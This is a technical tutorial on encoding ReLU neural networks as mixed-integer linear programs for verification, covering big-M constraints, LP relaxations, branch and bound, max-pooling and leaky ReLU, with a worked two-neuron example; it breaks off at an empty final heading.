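# Mixed-integer linear programming encodings of ReLU networks

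## What is being asked when a network is verified by integer programming?

Verifying a trained neural network means proving that it behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set, or finding an input on which it does not. Many networks consist of weighted sums and one non-linear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Such a network can be described exactly by linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A problem of this form is called a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). General-purpose software for solving MILPs, which companies use to decide where to build warehouses, for example, existed long before anyone applied it to neural networks. With the right encoding, the same software can prove a property of a network or produce a counterexample.

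*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) traces the demand for such proofs to aviation research in the early 2000s. That demand grew about a decade later, when researchers found that tiny, targeted changes to an image can make a good classifier fail. In one example from the survey, a standard network labels a photograph of a Siberian husky as a wallaby after a change too small to matter to a person.

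### The network and the question

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and sums the results, plus a constant called its bias. This total is the neuron's pre-activation, written s. A ReLU neuron then outputs max(0, s), which is s when s is positive (the neuron is active) and 0 otherwise (it is inactive). The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Verification starts after training has set the weights and biases, so it treats them all as constants.

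A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), output = h1 + h2.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons that turns (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79. It appears to approximate the larger of its two inputs, though few networks are this easy to read. The verification question is how far the output can be from the larger input when both inputs are between 0 and 100. Testing more inputs may reveal a larger error than any found so far, but it can't establish the maximum, because infinitely many inputs remain untested.

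A verification question specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet throughout that region. The condition has to be mathematical. This rules out the most natural condition, that the network recognizes dogs correctly, for example, because nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to define. A network is robust around a correctly classified image if no small change to the image alters the network's answer.

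Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1 and can change by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.30 can take any value from 0.20 to 0.40, and a pixel of brightness 0.95 can take any value from 0.85 to 1. The permitted images form a box with one dimension per pixel. The classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities, but this doesn't change their order, so the verifier can ignore it. The network is robust on this image if the right class has the highest score for every image in the box.

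Problems in VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, ask whether any input in a given region produces an output in a forbidden set (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026, *Iterated Narrow Networks*). The inputs need not be images. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

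For the classifier, choose one wrong class and consider the quantity

wrong score − right score

over all permitted images. Its maximum settles the question for that class, and the verifier can treat the other wrong classes the same way. Often the verifier needs only the sign of the maximum. Suppose it has established, by whatever means, that the difference never exceeds −0.2. Then the right class wins by at least 0.2 on every image in the box, including all those that nobody has tried, and that is a proof. An upper bound far above the true maximum is just as good for this purpose, so long as it is negative.

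A counterexample requires only one permitted image with a positive difference, which anyone can check by running the network. The network misclassifies that image, though it may pick a third class that scores even higher than the wrong class being tested. If the maximum difference is exactly zero, the two classes tie, and the user has to specify whether a tie counts as a failure. The question stays open as long as the best known upper bound is positive and no counterexample is known.

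### Linear programs and binary variables

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear equations and inequalities. The points that satisfy these constraints form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. For the bounded problems considered here, if an optimum exists, at least one corner of the polyhedron attains it. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

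Most of the verification question is already linear. The limits on the pixels are linear inequalities, the weighted sums are linear equations, and the difference between two scores is a linear expression. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that without the ReLUs, ordinary linear programming would solve the whole problem.

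Each ReLU, however, follows one of two linear rules. Its output equals s when s ≥ 0, and 0 when s ≤ 0. Fixing the rule for each neuron leaves a linear program. A binary variable z can represent the choice, with z = 1 if the neuron is active (output s) and z = 0 if it is inactive (output 0). A few linear inequalities, the big-M constraints described in the next section, make the neuron follow the rule that z selects.

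Some neurons need no binary variable. Suppose the pre-activation s provably stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u over the chosen region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and a single linear equation describes it. If l < 0 < u, the bounds leave both phases possible, and the neuron is called unstable. In the small network above, both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. If the region shrinks to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, both pre-activations range from 0 to 1.5, so both neurons are stable and the network is the function 2·x1. This is one reason small perturbations are easier to verify than large ones.

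The solver first lets the binary variable of each unstable neuron take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program called its LP relaxation. A value such as z = 0.75 doesn't correspond to any state of a real neuron. But the relaxation keeps every true solution and only adds false ones, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum, and computing it takes little work. Such a bound is called a dual bound, meaning a proven limit on the best value that the problem can reach. Texts that minimise, such as the chapter *Introduction and Concepts* from a book on MIP heuristics, describe it as a lower bound. The value at any true solution bounds the optimum from the other side.

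### Branch and bound

If the relaxation's bound is negative, verification is finished. Otherwise, the solver divides the problem. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer by the maker of a widely used solver, illustrates this with a whole-number variable whose value in the relaxation is 5.7. The solver creates one subproblem with the variable at most 5 and another with it at least 6, which excludes 5.7 but no whole number. For a binary variable z, the two subproblems are z = 0 and z = 1, so each split fixes the phase of one neuron.

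Applied to verification, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Solve the LP relaxation of the current problem. If it has no solution, or if its upper bound is already negative, discard the problem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
2. Otherwise look for a real counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input part of the relaxation's solution. If the true difference is positive, stop: the property is false.
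3. If neither happens, pick a binary variable with a fractional value and split the problem in two.
4. Do the same with each part. If no parts remain, the property is true.

Suppose the property to verify is that the small network's output never exceeds 2.5. This is equivalent to bounding the output minus 2.5 by zero, but comparing the output itself with 2.5 is simpler. In the relaxation, each unstable neuron can output at most (s + 2)/2, the height of the straight line between the two ends of its graph. The two limits add up to x1 + 2, so the relaxation's maximum is 3, reached at the input (1, 0) with both neurons at 1.5. The real network outputs 1 + 1 = 2 there, so this input is not a counterexample, and the solver has to branch.

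| Subproblem | Upper bound on the output | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron fixed | 3 | Splits on h1 |
| h1 inactive | 2 | Discards it |
| h1 active | 3 | Splits on h2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | Discards it |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 | Discards it |

No branches remain to be explored, so the output never exceeds 2.5. In the branch where h1 is inactive, the relaxation was tight enough that the solver did not have to fix h2 as active or inactive. Avoiding branching in this way makes the method usable on larger networks. If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 1.5, the input (1, 0) would have disproved it before any branching.

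An optimisation run normally continues until the upper bound meets the value of the best solution found, but verification can stop earlier. Bunel and colleagues set the threshold to zero at the start, so the solver discards every part of the search space that cannot contain a counterexample and spends no time locating the exact maximum. The exact maximum is mainly useful for measuring how safely the property holds or how badly it fails.

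Leading MILP solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX, Xpress and SCIP build on branch and bound with LP relaxations and add many refinements. According to Gurobi, the most important are cuts, which are extra inequalities that remove fractional points without removing any true solution.

### Why the problem is hard

With n unstable neurons there are 2^n ways to choose the phases, and in the worst case branch and bound visits a large share of them. Each choice that some input produces corresponds to a region on which the network is linear. The small network has four such regions, because the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 cut the square of inputs into four triangles. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, choices of phases.

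This number is an upper bound, and the true count is often lower for geometric reasons. Three neurons with the same two inputs define three lines in a plane, which divide it into at most seven regions, not eight. A single hidden layer can reach 2^n regions only if it has at least as many inputs as neurons. Image classifiers often have too many inputs for this limit to help, and depth can multiply regions even when there are few inputs. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and four neurons per layer in which every layer multiplies the number of linear pieces by four.

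There is strong reason to doubt that any method can work for all networks without examining a large number of pieces, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a yes answer can be checked quickly given a suitable hint, and that a polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Katz and colleagues stated this result for ReLU networks in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in the original proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

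Simplifying the network or the input region does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange showed that it remains hard with one hidden layer, one output and only separate limits on each input and output. It also remains hard for deeper networks in which every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for every input region that contains an open set, however simple its shape. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved NP-completeness for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and the paper leaves the cases of two and three open.

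Sälzer and Lange note that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because a program can try every combination of phases and solve a linear program for each. Stable neurons don't count toward this limit, so the difficulty comes from the unstable ones. The hardness results also describe the worst case. Their proofs use networks built to imitate logic puzzles, and a trained network may be far easier to verify. Translating the question into a MILP doesn't put it in a harder class, since deciding whether a MILP has a solution is also NP-complete.

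### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Exact verification can take a lot of computation, so many verifiers use approximations. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a counterexample, while an incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) explains the difference using the set of all outputs the network can produce from the permitted inputs. A complete verifier works with exactly this set, while an incomplete one replaces it with a larger set that is easier to handle. If the larger set contains no forbidden output, neither does the real one, so the property is proved. If the larger set does contain a forbidden output, it may be one that the network cannot produce.

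The first row of the table is an example of an incomplete verifier. The relaxation alone shows that the small network's output never exceeds 3, but it cannot determine whether the output also stays within 2.5, which it does. Adding branching makes the method complete, because there are only finitely many combinations of phases to check.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. All the methods in their survey are sound, so even the incomplete ones can be trusted when they report that a property holds. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier also leaves some questions unanswered under a time limit. The user can get more answers from a complete verifier by raising the limit, whereas a fixed relaxation that returns "unknown" will return the same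 result however much time it is given.

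## How is a ReLU written as linear constraints?

An unstable neuron with pre-activation s and output y = max(0, s) has bounds l < 0 < u on s. Its graph follows y = 0 from s = l to s = 0, then y = s from s = 0 to s = u. Linear constraints alone cannot describe this graph, because the points that satisfy them always form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. With l = −2 and u = 2, the graph contains (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint, (0, 1).

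The binary variable z, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, chooses between the two straight pieces. Four inequalities connect it to s and y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ s − l·(1 − z).

The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s hold for every ReLU, whatever z is, and stop the output from being too small. The inequalities y ≤ u·z and y ≤ s − l·(1 − z) stop it from being too large, and z determines which of them has any effect. These four inequalities are called the big-M formulation, after the large constants, traditionally written M, that multiply the binary variable. Here the constants are u and −l. Several groups published versions of this formulation in 2017, and *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) still teaches it to newcomers.

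### Why the encoding is exact

When z = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·z becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. Then y ≥ s requires s ≤ 0, so z can be 0 only when the ReLU is inactive. The remaining inequality becomes 0 ≤ s − l, which always holds because l is a lower bound on s.

Suppose instead that z = 1. Then y ≤ s − l·(1 − z) becomes y ≤ s, which together with y ≥ s forces y = s. Since y ≥ 0, s must also be at least 0, and y ≤ u already holds because u is an upper bound on s.

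Every solution of the inequalities lies on the graph of the ReLU. For example, if s = 1.2 in a neuron with bounds −2 and 2, z = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 1.2, which is impossible. With z = 1, y must be 1.2. Conversely, every point on the graph is a solution, with z = 0 if s is negative and z = 1 if s is positive. At s = 0, both values of z work and give y = 0.

The proof uses l and u only as valid bounds, so they don't have to be the tightest ones, but they must not be too tight. In the small network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the correct value of u is 2 for both neurons. Setting u to 0.5 instead would limit each neuron's output to 0.5, so the program's maximum for h1 + h2 would be 1. The solver would then confirm that the network's output never exceeds 1.5, although the real network outputs 2 at the input (1, 0). Constants that are too large leave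 the encoding correct, but they weaken the relaxation and, as Fang and Serra warn, cause numerical problems.

Many papers write the same encoding with one more variable. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, split the pre-activation into a positive part y and a negative part t:

s = y − t, y ≥ 0, t ≥ 0.

If s = −0.7, the intended split is y = 0 and t = 0.7. But adding the same positive number to both parts gives another solution, such as y = 1 and t = 1.7. Fischetti and Jo point out that minimising y + t would not be an acceptable way to remove these extra solutions, because it would also pull the pre-activations towards zero and so change the problem. Instead, the constraints y ≤ u·z and t ≤ −l·(1 − z) force one of the two parts to be zero. Replacing t by y − s turns them back into the four inequalities above, so the two versions have the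 same solutions and the same relaxation.

### Stable neurons need no binary variable

For a stable neuron, the equation y = s (if l ≥ 0) or y = 0 (if u ≤ 0) replaces all four inequalities. *EnerGNN* (2026), which puts a trained network inside combinatorial optimisation problems, therefore creates binary variables only for unstable neurons.

The encoding would still be correct with the binary variable left in place. If l is strictly positive, y ≥ s and y ≤ s − l·(1 − z) force z = 1, even if z is allowed to be fractional. If u is strictly negative, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·z likewise force z = 0. Removing the variable mainly makes the program smaller. Neurons that always output 0 can also be deleted. A neuron that always outputs s is a linear function of the previous layer, and Huchette and colleagues note that the weights of later layers can absorb it.

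Tjeng and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. On average, about 3,130 ReLUs were provably inactive and 1,553 provably active, so only 121 needed a binary variable.

### From one neuron to a whole network

Encoding a network means writing these constraints for every neuron and sharing the variables. The outputs y of one layer appear in the equations that define the pre-activations s of the next. The output layer has only equations, since it has no ReLUs. For the small network the complete program is:

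- maximise output, where output = h1 + h2
- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ s1, h1 ≤ 2·z1, h1 ≤ s1 + 2·(1 − z1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ s2, h2 ≤ 2·z2, h2 ≤ s2 + 2·(1 − z2)
- z1 and z2 are each 0 or 1

It has seven continuous variables, two binary variables, three equations and eight inequalities, not counting the limits on the inputs. In general, the encoding of a network with n inputs, p outputs and N ReLUs, of which m are unstable, has n + 2N + p continuous variables and m binary ones. It has N + p equations for the weighted sums, N − m equations for the stable neurons and 4m inequalities for the unstable ones.

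One of the classifiers in Fischetti and Jo's experiments takes images of 784 pixels as input and has three hidden layers of eight ReLUs, followed by ten outputs. If the outputs have no ReLUs and every hidden neuron is unstable, the program has 842 continuous variables, 24 binary variables, 34 equations and 96 inequalities. Adding pixels does not directly add binary variables, but it lengthens the first layer's equations, each of which has a weight for every pixel. Of the 6,480 weights in the 34 equations, 6,272 belong to the first layer. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, observe that few weights of a trained network are zero unless the training encourages it, so these equations are usually dense.

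The encoding is linear only because the weights are constants. During training the weights would be variables, and the equations would contain products of the weights and the outputs of earlier neurons, which are also variables. Fischetti and Jo therefore consider the model unsuitable for training.

This program becomes a verifier once it includes the condition that a counterexample must satisfy. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) proved that, for input and output sets described by linear constraints, the combined constraints have a solution exactly when some input in the first set produces an output in the second. Running the network on such an input gives a value for every variable in the program. Conversely, in any solution, the layer-by-layer constraints force the output variables to equal the network's own output.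 *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a program of this kind, without an objective, to check whether some input makes the output reach a chosen threshold.

Without an output condition, finding a solution is trivial, which is unusual for a big-M model. Fischetti and Jo note that any permitted input extends to a solution, which is unique except for the binaries of neurons whose pre-activation is exactly 0. A solver can therefore obtain a lower bound on the maximum by running the network on any input, and can improve it with a fast local search. Choosing the binaries first works less well, because there may be no input that produces the chosen combination of phases. The dual bound is harder to obtain and depends on the relaxation.

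### The triangle relaxation

Now let z take any value between 0 and 1. To see which pairs (s, y) this permits, eliminate z. The inequality y ≤ u·z requires

z ≥ y/u,

and the inequality y ≤ s − l·(1 − z) requires

z ≤ 1 − (y − s)/(−l).

A suitable z exists exactly when the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. Since y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, any such z automatically lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying both limits by the positive number −l·u and collecting the terms in y gives (u − l)·y ≤ u·(s − l), or

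y ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

This is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle. No convex relaxation of the neuron that uses only l and u can therefore be tighter.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the triangle as three inequalities with no binary variable. Its verifier, Planet, uses a solver for logical formulas to choose the phases and a linear program built from the triangles to rule out infeasible combinations. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that relaxing the big-M formulation gives the same region.

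The triangle's greatest error is at s = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0 but the relaxation allows any output up to −l·u/(u − l), which is 1 for bounds −2 and 2. Bunel and colleagues compare the triangle with the looser relaxation in Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues used on the aircraft networks. Until Reluplex splits a neuron, it replaces the triangle's sloping upper edge with the flat limit y ≤ u. For the small network, the flat limits would allow each neuron to output 2 at any input, so the bound on the output would be 4 instead of 3.

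In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) use two terms to describe the quality of such encodings. A formulation is sharp if its LP relaxation, projected onto the original variables, equals the convex hull of the set it encodes (the smallest convex set containing it). The triangle shows that the big-M formulation is sharp when s is treated as a single variable. A formulation is ideal if the binary variables are integers at every corner of its LP relaxation. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but the converse is false.

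The big-M formulation of a single ReLU is also ideal in this setting. The relaxation has three variables, s, y and z, so at each corner at least three of the inequalities must hold as equations. The four inequalities already imply 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, so nothing else is needed, and there are only four ways to leave one out:

| Inequality left out | Corner (s, y, z) |
|---|---|
| y ≥ s | (l, 0, 0) |
| y ≤ s − l·(1 − z) | (0, 0, 0) |
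| y ≤ u·z | (0, 0, 1) |
| y ≥ 0 | (u, u, 1) |

The relaxation is a tetrahedron, and z is 0 or 1 at all four vertices. If the optimisation problem consists of this one neuron, with s as its input, a single linear program therefore gives the exact answer without branching. The formulation is generally no longer ideal, or even sharp, when s is a weighted sum of several inputs that have their own bounds. In both neurons of the small network, s is such a sum, which is why the network's relaxation overshoots.

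### The small network, solved by hand

The relaxation of the small network reaches its maximum of 3 at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1 and both relaxed outputs are 1.5. At this point z must be 0.75, because its lower limit, y/u, and its upper limit, 1 − (1.5 − 1)/2, both equal 0.75.

The true maximum is 2. If both neurons are active, the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the output is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. If neither is active, the output is 0.

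To prove the limit of 2.5, the solver branches on z1 first. Setting z1 = 0 forces h1 = 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Only h2 remains, and its upper bound, (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, has a maximum of 2 at the input (1, −1).

Setting z1 = 1 forces h1 = x1 + x2, with x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The upper limit on the output is now

(x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which is 3 at the input (1, 1). Fixing h1 correctly has not lowered the bound at all. At (1, 1) the relaxation has the correct value for h1, which is 2, but s2 is 0, exactly where the triangle of h2 is tallest. The relaxed h2 is 1 instead of 0, with z2 = 0.5. The solver therefore splits this branch on z2, and no relaxed neuron remains in either part.

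| Fixed binaries | Expression to maximise | Region | Bound | An input that attains it | Real output there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x1 + 2 | The whole square | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| z1 = 0 | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| z1 = 1 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 3 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ x2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 1 | 2·x1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≥ x2 | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

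The proof takes five linear programs. Trying all four combinations of phases directly would take only four, so branch and bound is slightly less efficient on a network this small. It saves work when the solver can discard branches early.

The same five programs would prove any limit that is at least 2 but less than 3. A limit of 3 or more needs only the first program, and any limit below 2 is false. The order of the search can vary. The first relaxation reaches 3 at every input with x1 = 1, including (1, 0), and many LP algorithms return a corner solution, such as the one at (1, 1), where z1 is already 1 and z2 is 0.5. The solver would then branch on z2 first, and because the network is symmetric, the tree would be the same size.

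### One constant or two

Some early encodings used one constant for both the lower and upper bounds. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) chose a number M for each neuron such that s is at least −M and the output is at most M. Two of their six inequalities, s ≤ M·z and s ≥ −M·(1 − z), follow from the other four. Lomuscio and Maganti used a single "sufficiently large" M and reversed the binary, so that 1 means inactive.

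If M replaces both u and −l, the upper edge of the triangle becomes y ≤ (s + M)/2. This makes no difference in the small network, where the bounds are −2 and 2 and M = 2. But for a neuron with bounds −0.2 and 2, separate constants limit the relaxed output at s = 0 to 0.4/2.2, or about 0.18. The single constant M = 2 allows an output of 1 there. Even at the lower bound, s = −0.2, it allows a relaxed output as high as 0.9, while separate constants force the output to be 0.

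Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs by replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, and leaving the rest of their verifier unchanged. The average time per image rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds, and the average number of nodes in the search tree from about 2 to 1,279. The share of images on which the solver ran out of time rose from 0 to 3%. Most of the additional time went into computing bounds before the main search, probably because a looser relaxation of one layer also loosens the bounds computed for the next. The main search also slowed down, from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

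This makes the single constant hard to justify. Separate constants add no variables or inequalities, and a program that computes M usually has the lower and upper bounds already. Cheng and colleagues, for example, calculated both for each neuron before choosing M.

### Encodings without constants

Solvers also accept formulations of this choice without big-M constants. All of them start from the split s = y − t and require that y or t be zero. The equation y·t = 0 states this requirement but is not linear. An indicator constraint instead applies a linear constraint only when a binary variable has a given value, so that z = 0 implies y ≤ 0 and z = 1 implies t ≤ 0. Fischetti and Jo used constraints of this kind and explain that the solver either converts them into big-M inequalities, if it can find finite constants, or enforces them during the search. They warn that such constraints tend to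 produce very hard problems.

A special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1) is a list of variables of which at most one may be non-zero. *PySCIPOpt-ML* (Turner, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023), a software package that inserts trained models into optimisation problems, offers an encoding in which y and t form such a set. This encoding needs no binary variable and no bounds. Indicator constraints are closely related, since according to the documentation of SCIP, the package's solver, an indicator constraint is equivalent to a linear constraint with an extra variable for its violation, plus an SOS1 containing that variable and the binary variable.

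The disadvantage is that the LP relaxation ignores the SOS1 condition, so only branching can enforce it. The relaxation keeps only y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, which put no upper limit on y. For the small network, the first relaxation would then have no finite maximum. Fixing the phase of h1 would not help, because h2 could still grow without limit. Without other bounds on the outputs, the solver would have to fix the phases of both neurons in every branch, which takes seven linear programs instead of five.

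The choice therefore depends on how good the available bounds are. In the user forum exchange *How to transform a big M into an SOS constraint in Gurobi?*, Achterberg and Fernández (2016) discuss this trade-off. The big-M version has the tighter relaxation, but a very large M slows down the linear programs and makes their solutions less accurate. Gurobi's *Dealing with big-M constraints* likewise recommends considering SOS or indicator constraints when no reasonable bound is available. The two forms can also end up the same, because Gurobi often rewrites SOS constraints in big-M form automatically if the required constant is below a set limit.

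Turner and colleagues let the user choose between big-M and SOS1 because a network embedded in a larger planning problem may receive inputs without specified limits. In the robustness problems that verifiers solve, every pixel has a minimum and maximum permitted value, so every neuron has finite bounds and big-M can always be used.

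## How are max-pooling, residual connections and output conditions encoded?

Image classifiers usually contain layers other than weighted sums and ReLUs, and a counterexample may fall into any of several wrong classes. A MILP can represent these layers and output conditions exactly if each is piecewise linear, meaning that it follows one of finitely many linear rules. Those with only one rule need no binary variables.

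### Layers that are already linear

A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each sum is an ordinary pre-activation, except that most of its weights are zero and neurons at different positions share the rest. Average pooling replaces a block of values with their mean, which is also a weighted sum.

Batch normalisation rescales pre-activations. During training it uses the mean and spread of the current batch of examples, but after training it uses stored constants, which makes it linear. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore folds it into the weights and bias of the preceding layer. For example, if s = 2x + 1 and the normalisation computes 2·(s − 3)/4 + 0.5, the two steps combine into x − 0.5.

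A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, y = F(x) + x. This adds one linear equation to the encoding, but x now affects y along two paths, and a program that computes bounds has to combine them. Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and F(x) = ReLU(−x), which is between 0 and 1. Adding the two intervals gives −1 to 2 for y, but the true range is 0 to 1 because F(x) cancels x whenever x is negative. With the wider interval, a ReLU applied to y would be classified as unstable and given a binary variable, even though it is always active. The LP relaxation avoids this error here because both paths share the variable x. It keeps F(x) between −x and (1 − x)/2, which gives exactly 0 to 1 for y.

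### Max-pooling

Max-pooling replaces a block of values with the largest one. Let y = max(v1, …, vm), where each candidate vi has bounds li and ui. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary variable zi for each candidate, equal to 1 for the winner, and require

y ≥ vi and y ≤ vi + (1 − zi)·(Ui − li) for every i, and z1 + … + zm = 1,

where Ui is the highest upper bound among the other candidates. If zi = 1, the two inequalities for vi force y = vi, and the remaining lower limits ensure that no other candidate is larger. If zi = 0, another candidate wins, so y is at most Ui. Since vi ≥ li, the right-hand side is at least Ui, and the constraint has no effect.

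A candidate whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound can be left out from the start. Take four candidates with these bounds:

| Candidate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Coefficient Ui − li |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| v2 | 1 | 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| v3 | −1 | 0.5 | Eliminated, since v2 ≥ 1 |
| v4 | 0 | 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

Suppose v1 = 2.5, v2 = 2 and v4 = 1. Setting z1 = 1 gives y = 2.5, the correct maximum. Setting z2 = 1 would require y to be at most 2 and at least 2.5, which is impossible, and z4 = 1 fails in the same way. If elimination leaves only one candidate, y equals it, and *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) encodes this with a linear equation, as one would for a stable neuron.

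With fractional binaries, y can be as high as 3.875 for the same three values. Bunel and colleagues use a slightly larger coefficient because they take the highest upper bound of all candidates, including vi itself. In the example, this changes only the coefficient of v2, from 2 to 3, but it allows y = 4.25, which is more than any candidate can reach.

Cheng and colleagues instead compute a four-way maximum in pairs, as max(max(v1, v2), max(v3, v4)). Each pair needs only one binary, because a second would always be 1 minus the first. This gives three binaries in total. Tjeng and colleagues use four, but an equation links them, so only three are free. However, comparing bounds only within pairs can fail to eliminate an input that cannot be the maximum. In the example, v3 can exceed v4, so comparing those two does not eliminate v3, although the bounds on v2 rule it out.

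If v3 is removed first, neither encoding always has the tighter relaxation:

| v1, v2, v4 | True maximum | Relaxed limit, one choice among three | Relaxed limit, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 3.875 | 3.8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |

A pairwise maximum can be written using a ReLU, since max(v1, v2) = v2 + ReLU(v1 − v2). Bunel and colleagues used a rewriting of this kind for Reluplex, which did not support max-pooling. In a MILP, the rewriting does not change the encoding. For example, with bounds of −4 and 2 on v1 − v2, the big-M constraints for this ReLU are the same as those for the maximum itself.

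These coefficients are all computed as if the candidates varied independently, but the candidates are often linear functions of the same inputs. Suppose v1 = x1 + x2 and v2 = x1 − x2, the pre-activations of the small network, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each candidate ranges from −2 to 2, so Tjeng and colleagues' coefficient is 4. But v1 − v2 = 2·x2 and v2 − v1 = −2·x2 are both at most 2. Anderson and colleagues use this largest difference as the coefficient. The relaxation then gives y ≤ x1 + 1 instead of y ≤ x1 + 2, which lowers the maximum of y in the relaxation from 3 to 2, the true maximum.

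With more than two candidates, Anderson and colleagues' constraint for vi has a separate coefficient for each rival:

y ≤ vi + the sum over j of Dij·zj,

where Dij is the largest value of vj − vi over the box of inputs. Tjeng and colleagues use one coefficient for all rivals, so it has to allow for the worst of them.

A maximum y needs no binary variables if the objective minimises y. The constraints y ≥ vi are enough, because the solver will lower y until it equals the largest vi. *Core Operations*, part of the documentation for Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify software, describes a one-sided maximum of this kind and warns users to apply it only when minimising.

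### Leaky ReLU

A leaky ReLU outputs max(α·s, s) for a constant α between 0 and 1, so a negative pre-activation shrinks instead of becoming zero. With α = 0.1, s = −1 gives −0.1. Anderson and colleagues encode it with one binary variable:

y ≥ s, y ≥ α·s, y ≤ s − (1 − α)·l·(1 − z), y ≤ α·s + (1 − α)·u·z.

Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary ReLU constraints. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extends the approach to activation functions with any number of linear pieces, including the step functions in networks that store values with only a few bits.

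### When any wrong class may win

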